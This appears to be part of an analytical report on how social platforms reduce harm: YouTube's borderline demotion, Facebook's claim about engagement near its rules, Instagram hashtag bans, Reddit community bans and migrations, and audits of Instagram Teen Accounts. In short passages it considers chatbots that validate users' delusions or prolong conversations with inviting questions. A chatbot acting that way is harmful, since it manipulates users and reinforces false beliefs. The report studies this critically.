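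If harm is proportional to viewing time, the concentration of viewing among a few people strongly favours targeted measures. The average participant in the top 0.6% watched more than 600 times as much extremist content as the average participant outside it. In the alcohol studies, the heaviest drinkers' risk was only around five times that of other drinkers, so most of the harm occurred among the others. Heavy viewers are also easier to find than vulnerable chatbot users, because their subscriptions and viewing histories identify them.

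Knowing what to do about these viewers is much harder than finding them. They chose the channels, so removing the videos takes away something they want. Hiding recommendations from people who don't subscribe would barely affect them, since people subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of videos from extremist channels on YouTube. Viewing time is also an imperfect measure of harm, because one video could badly affect someone in a crisis, while another hundred hours may hardly change a committed viewer's beliefs.

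### YouTube's reduction of borderline recommendations

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules. Examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. The videos remained available to anyone who searched for them or subscribed to the channel. Human evaluators rated videos for accuracy and potential harm, and YouTube trained a classifier on their ratings to demote similar videos across the site.

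By the end of the year, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reports a 70% average drop in US watch time of this content from recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. The company compared four weeks in September and October 2019 with when it first took action.

The 70% drop applies only to viewing that came from these recommendations. If they had supplied a fifth of all borderline viewing, the total would have fallen by 14%, or by less if some viewers reached the same videos another way. YouTube also defined the category itself and published no comparison with users whose recommendations stayed the same, so some of the drop could reflect changes in the news or in what people uploaded.

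Outside research supports the direction of the change but can't confirm its size. Chen and colleagues cite simulations in which automated viewers following chains of recommendations encountered problematic videos less often over this period. They also cite later studies in which people who watched misinformation on some topics still got recommendations for more of it. Their own data start in July 2020, so those data can't show what changed in 2019. In them, 48% of the recommendations beside an alternative video led to another alternative channel, and 41% of those beside an extremist video led to another extremist one. The policy may have protected casual viewers much better than committed ones, although YouTube's borderline category differs from both the alternative and extremist categories.

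Overall use probably fell only slightly. Borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%*. Even if viewers had watched nothing in its place, total US watch time would have fallen by less than 1%.

### When reducing harm was cheap

Replacing bad content can increase use. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The company says it has no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging than others on average. Meta, however, has reported that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of its rules. If YouTube is right about its own site, more popular videos could replace its rare harmful ones.

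The five methods that Stray and colleagues tested had quite different side effects. The most promising, which moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, reduced hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening users' reported experience. Adding news reduced hostility about as much (0.044) but worsened the experience by 0.068. Posts chosen to challenge political stereotypes worsened it by 0.064 and had no significant effect on hostility. A fourth method, which replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, reduced time spent on X and also had no significant effect on hostility.

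Stray and colleagues suggest that the news and stereotype methods were unpopular because they replaced posts that users valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Reordering a feed keeps more of what its user selected. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

Time spent would have been a misleading guide to these costs. People who got extra news reported worse experiences overall, but they seem to have spent more time on X. Their use of Facebook fell, so a company that looked only at use would have counted the extra news as a success on X and a failure on Facebook.

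None of these studies found a way to protect the few committed viewers of extremist channels without taking away much of what other users value. The successful changes removed things that most people didn't especially want. Nobody has shown that a platform can protect people who seek out the harmful content in the same way.

### What carries over to chatbots

The lesson about measurement applies most directly to chatbots. A developer who sees longer conversations can't tell whether the answers have become more useful or the conversations have just become harder to leave. For example, ending every answer with an inviting question could raise p in Kleinberg and colleagues' model without raising v. Asking users later whether a conversation was worth their time would help distinguish the two, though it would miss people who are content with a false belief.

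Demoting items carries over less well to chatbots. A video is the same for everyone who watches it, so one careful rating can protect millions of viewers. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody can rate it in advance. A gate for chatbots therefore has to rate each answer in context, as the model writes it, because the same validation can help one user and harm another.

A developer could make a chatbot work more like a recommender system by having it write several answers and show the one that scores best. Scoring answers by predicted engagement would repeat the problem with Twitter's feed. The developer could instead follow Milli and colleagues' adjusted feed and use the risk of harm to choose between answers the user would like about equally.

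The figures on concentration probably don't carry over to chatbots, so the finding that few people stumble into extreme videos can't be used to estimate how many users stumble into delusions. People have to find an extremist channel and keep returning to it, and their subscriptions leave a record. But a chatbot user can receive a lot of validation from a product they opened for office work, as Eugene Torres did.

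Chatbots have one advantage over recommender systems, which can only show posts that someone has already written. Milli and colleagues suspect that users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents, but that there were few among the twenty or so they could choose from. A chatbot can write the missing answer itself, such as a kind reply that still corrects a false belief.

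## Evidence from content moderation

*Content moderation* determines which posts a platform permits, and ranking determines which of those a user sees. Platforms enforce their rules by removing posts, closing communities or limiting who can see them. Much of this happens in public, so outsiders have been able to follow what users did after a restriction and, in a few cases, where they went.

### Engagement near the prohibited line

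In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote a note on how the company enforces its rules. The text is in an email released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Zuckerberg reported that people engage more with a post the closer it gets to what Facebook prohibits, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. He said this happened wherever Facebook drew the line and in almost every category, from revealing photos to offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

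An invented example shows why a stricter rule might not solve the problem. Suppose posts range from 0 to 10 in how provocative they are, and a post at level s gets 10 + s² reactions per thousand views. If Facebook prohibits everything above 9, the most engaging permitted posts get 91 reactions. If it lowers the limit to 7, they get 59. But a mild post at level 3 gets only 19, so anyone who wants an audience still gains by posting as close to the limit as possible. The stricter rule removes the worst posts but leaves this incentive, which was Zuckerberg's main concern.

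His claim may also be the stronger one that people enjoy seeing somebody almost break a rule, so engagement depends on a post's distance from the line. Posts at level 7 would then become as popular under the new rule as posts at level 9 were under the old one. It is unclear from the note which of these Facebook had found. A stricter line makes the remaining posts less tempting if engagement depends only on how provocative a post is, but not if it depends on the distance from the line.

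Facebook's remedy was to show borderline posts to fewer people. A post's total engagement is its views multiplied by its engagement per view, so this works only if the cut in views outweighs the extra engagement per view. A post that gets three times as many reactions per view as a mild one, for example, must get less than a third of the views:

| Post | Reactions per 1,000 views | Total with 1,000 views each | Views after demotion | Total after demotion |
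|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Provocative | 200 | 200 | 600 | 120 |
| At the line | 300 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

In this example, demotion removes the advantage of posting content that almost breaks the rules, but a moderately provocative post still gets more views than a mild one. Facebook would have to cut the moderately provocative post's views below 500 to remove the incentive to provoke altogether.

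Demotion does less harm than removal when the classifier makes a mistake, because people who look for the post can still find it, as they could with YouTube's demoted videos. Zuckerberg also planned to let users switch the milder feed off. People who like provocative content could then keep seeing it, but susceptible users may be among those most drawn to it, and they could opt out of the protection too.

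Nobody outside Facebook seems to have published a test of the claim about the line. The evidence that provocative content attracts engagement in general is better. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) cites work by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showing that toxic content promotes engagement and that reducing exposure to it can lower use. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X also supports this, but YouTube says it has no evidence that its own borderline videos are more engaging than others. None of these studies changed where a platform draws the line. A platform could test the claim by tightening a rule in some countries only, then comparing how people respond to posts just inside the old limit and just inside the new one.

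There is even less evidence that demotion changes incentives. Zuckerberg writes that photos close to the nudity line got more engagement before Facebook changed their distribution, which implies that they no longer did, but he gives no figures. Demotion would also reduce total engagement almost automatically, because people can't react to posts they don't see. To show that the incentive had changed, Facebook would need evidence that people had started to post milder things.

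### Restricted hashtags on Instagram

Pro-eating-disorder communities present disordered eating as a lifestyle rather than an illness. Instagram blocked searches for several of their hashtags and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users then moved to variant spellings the restrictions didn't cover, such as the misspelling of "thigh gap" in the paper's title.

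Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the variant spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community did. The headline adds that banning words makes the problem worse. That is possible, but people who learn a new spelling are probably more committed or more unwell than those who don't, so the variants could have contained darker posts even if the restrictions had changed nobody's behaviour. A count of posts also leaves out anyone who searched for an original tag, found nothing and gave up. If there were many such people, the restrictions may have protected casual visitors while doing nothing for, or even harming, those who were already ill.

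*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes how users kept adapting, changing #proana to #proanaa and later dropping hashtags and other textual clues. Posts without tags are harder for newcomers to find, but also harder for moderators and anyone who wants to offer help.

Chancellor and her colleagues suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to help organisations on the results page. They also suggested that Instagram offer recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. Both measures would be triggered only by a search, and they are so mild that a false alarm would do almost no harm. These were suggestions rather than findings, so it is unknown how many people would follow the links.

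### Reddit's bans

Closing a whole community is a blunter measure, but it is easier to study, because its members often keep posting elsewhere under the same names. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed overweight people, and a smaller racist forum. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, matched each regular user of these forums with someone who posted in similar forums and had an account of similar age, popularity and activity. They then compared how the two groups changed:

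| | r/fatpeoplehate | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users studied | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 21% | 19% |
| Matched users who stopped posting | 10% | 16% |
| Fall in hateful words, hand-checked list | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in hateful words, automatic list | 82% | 59% |

The falls in the use of hateful words are measured against the matched users and cover people who stayed on Reddit. Many of these people moved to other forums on the site, where the use of hateful words didn't rise significantly.

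However, Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that this analysis includes what people wrote in the banned forums. Suppose a user wrote half their comments in a forum where 10% of their comments contained a slur, and the other half in places where 1% did. Their overall rate was 5.5%. If the forum closes and they write everything in the other places, the rate falls to 1%, a drop of 82%, even though the user behaves the same way in any given place.

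They avoided this problem in their own study of June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums but left their members' accounts open. They counted only comments made outside the banned forums, and compared the members with other Reddit users before and after the ban. The members used about 20% fewer slurs afterwards, even compared with other people in the same discussions. The studies cover different forums and count different words, but 20% is probably the better guide to how much a ban changes people's behaviour. The larger figures also matter for people who were targets of abuse on Reddit, because the posts in the closed forums disappeared from the site.

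The most active members also wrote 10% more comments on the rest of Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko conclude that a platform can reduce hate speech without losing engagement. This was true on average, but the fall in slurs came from users of right-wing forums, while the rise in comments came from users of left-wing forums. So the result doesn't show that the same people became both less hateful and more active. The number of comments also doesn't show whether users enjoyed Reddit as much as before.

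### When a community moves elsewhere

Neither study measured what people wrote after leaving Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on a rival site, Voat, where the abuse continued in similar forums. They wrote that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem".

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities to their new websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most users from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers compared the 120 days before each restriction with the 120 days after it:

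| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |
| Immediate change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Change in toxicity, same users | +32% | +10% (not significant) |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the immediate falls in daily posts. They calculated these by fitting one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, then dividing the gap between the lines on the day of the restriction by the average before the move. Total posts, however, fell by only 10% for r/The_Donald and rose by 15% for r/Incels.

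The difference arises partly because r/Incels was growing quickly before the ban and would probably have had far more posts if Reddit had left it alone. On the new site for r/The_Donald, activity rose sharply after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The totals may also include some days of spam that the researchers left out of their lines. Still, a reader who saw only the percentages could easily conclude that most of the activity had gone for good.

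The drop in participation is much clearer. The number of people posting fell by half in one community and by 87% in the other, and fewer newcomers arrived. Those who moved posted more than the average member had on Reddit, mainly because they had already been the most active. Users whose names could be matched across the sites typically posted less than before.

The increase in toxicity among former r/The_Donald users can't be due to milder users staying behind, because it was measured in the same people on both sites. It may not mean their views had hardened, though, since Reddit's rules no longer applied to them and they could post things they would previously have held back. The comparison also leaves out anyone who had no toxic posts on one of the two sites.

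A simple formula shows how displacement affects the total harm. If a share m of the posts reappears elsewhere, and each is k times as harmful as before, then

harm after the ban / harm before the ban = m × k

The ban on r/The_Donald reduced toxic posting overall only if the fall in posts outweighed any rise in the share that were toxic. Daily posts immediately fell to 45% of their earlier average, while the toxic share rose by 42% among posts mentioning the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats. If that rise applied to all posts, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by 36%. But if we use the totals, posts fell by only 10%, and an 11% rise in the toxic share would cancel the benefit. The same study can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the ban reduced toxic posting, depending on which figures are used.

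The true value of m is probably higher than either figure, because the researchers tracked only one new site for each community. After the r/Incels ban, for example, an older Reddit forum called r/Braincels reportedly became popular.

A ban may also affect outsiders and members differently. An insult on an isolated website may never reach the person it is about, so a ban could protect outsiders even if m × k is above 1. But a lonely man who follows r/Incels to a site where 2,270 people write more than 18,088 people did before will find fewer casual visitors who might disagree with him, and counts of toxic words can't show whether he is worse off.

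Before-and-after studies like these can show that behaviour on a platform changed suddenly when a rule changed, and a matched comparison group helps to rule out other causes, such as news events. To show that the harm itself fell, researchers would also have to follow the people who left. Likewise, a chatbot company that sees fewer users in crisis after making its product less agreeable would have to follow the users who left to show that the harm fell.

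### Recovery and peer-support posts

People recovering from eating disorders, or supporting others who have them, write about the same subjects as people who promote eating disorders. Some posts are easy to classify, such as agreements to exchange cruel comments that encourage starvation. But *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* argues that much of the content "blurs the line". A photo of a very thin body could be a boast, a plea for help or a "before" picture from someone who is now well, and the image alone may not show which.

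A rule against such posts will therefore remove some that help people. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens to recovery or peer-support posts. The closest figure comes from Zuckerberg's 2018 note, where he wrote that Facebook's reviewers got more than one in ten decisions wrong, depending on the type of content. They reviewed over two million items a day, so an error rate of one in ten would mean over 200,000 mistakes daily. But the error rate covers everything from nudity to firearms, and it includes harmful posts that reviewers left up as well as harmless ones they took down.

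The error rate for support posts could be higher or lower, and its effect depends on how common these posts are. If they outnumbered harmful posts five to one and reviewers misjudged a tenth of each, more than a third of removals would be mistakes. In January 2025, Zuckerberg gave "too many mistakes" as a reason for loosening Meta's rules (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). It is still unknown how much mistaken removals affect people in recovery.

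A platform could estimate how often it removes posts wrongly by asking clinicians and people who have recovered to judge a random sample of removed posts. Counting successful appeals would be easier but misleading, because someone who is ill and ashamed may not appeal. It would be harder to measure what readers lose when a support group disappears. The studies of hashtags and bans counted posts and words, so they can't show whether anyone's health improved or worsened.

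Facebook has also used detection to offer help. After someone broadcast their suicide live, the company trained its systems to flag posts that suggested a risk, and a large team responded to the flags, usually within minutes. Zuckerberg wrote that this had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. He didn't say how many of them were in danger or how many calls were false alarms. Those numbers matter more when first responders are sent to someone than when the person is only shown a link to a helpline.

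### Instagram's Teen Accounts

A platform can also limit how many users a restriction affects by applying it only to minors. In September 2024 Instagram's owner, Meta, announced Teen Accounts and said it would place all teenagers on Instagram in them automatically. The accounts are private by default, with the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. They mute notifications between 10 pm and 7 am and remind users to leave the app after 60 minutes a day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings.

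Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes tests of 47 safety features, including older ones that Meta lists for teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy set up accounts posing as teenagers, parents and hostile adults, then tried to use or evade each feature. They found that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with significant limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Every feature meant to limit sensitive content failed, eight in total. A filter for offensive language let through a message that insulted the recipient and told her to kill herself.

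Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* describes a smaller 2025 test in which Instagram recommended sensitive content to all five test accounts and content about body image or disordered eating to four of them. Campaigners for stricter regulation were involved in both projects, but the tests are concrete enough for Meta or anyone else to repeat. They can also lead to improvements. In March 2025, adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, but Meta had fixed this by the second round of Fairplay's tests that summer.

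Meta said that Fairplay's report misrepresented its work and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact, according to The Independent. Both sides could be right, because a filter that halved the number of harmful posts a teenager sees would still fail a test that looks for any. Test accounts can show that a protection has gaps, and sometimes how to get around it, but not how much harmful content real teenagers see or how it affects them. Meta has the data to show this, but its claim means little without knowing how large the reductions were and which teenagers it used for comparison.

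A follow-up audit found similar problems on other platforms. Between December 2025 and June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*, 51 of them were broken, buried or missing, and users could get around restrictions on self-harm and eating-disorder content. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* explains that the count includes features that may work but are too hard to find in the settings. Counting these is reasonable when a child has to switch the feature on, but it means that not all 51 had technical faults.

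Settings that are hard to find are a bigger problem if platforms rely on families to use them. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) says that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls. Defaults protect every teenager whose age the platform knows, while parental controls protect only those whose parents find and use them. The teenagers most at risk may be less likely to have such parents.

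Internal records from lawsuits in the United States suggest that the companies could settle much of this dispute. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared such records with the risk assessments that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube produced for European regulators. It found that the companies already collect and analyse the data needed to judge whether their protections work, but rarely disclose the results. The comparison is evidence of what Meta can measure, but it does not establish whether Teen Accounts work.

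Meta could study the restrictions' effect without an experiment by comparing what users see, and how often they report distress or unwanted contact, in the weeks before and after they turn 16. At 16 they can loosen the settings without asking a parent, but little else about their lives changes that day, so a sudden rise in these reports would suggest that the restrictions had been protecting them. The comparison would miss teenagers who had told Instagram they were adults, and any who had already moved to another app.
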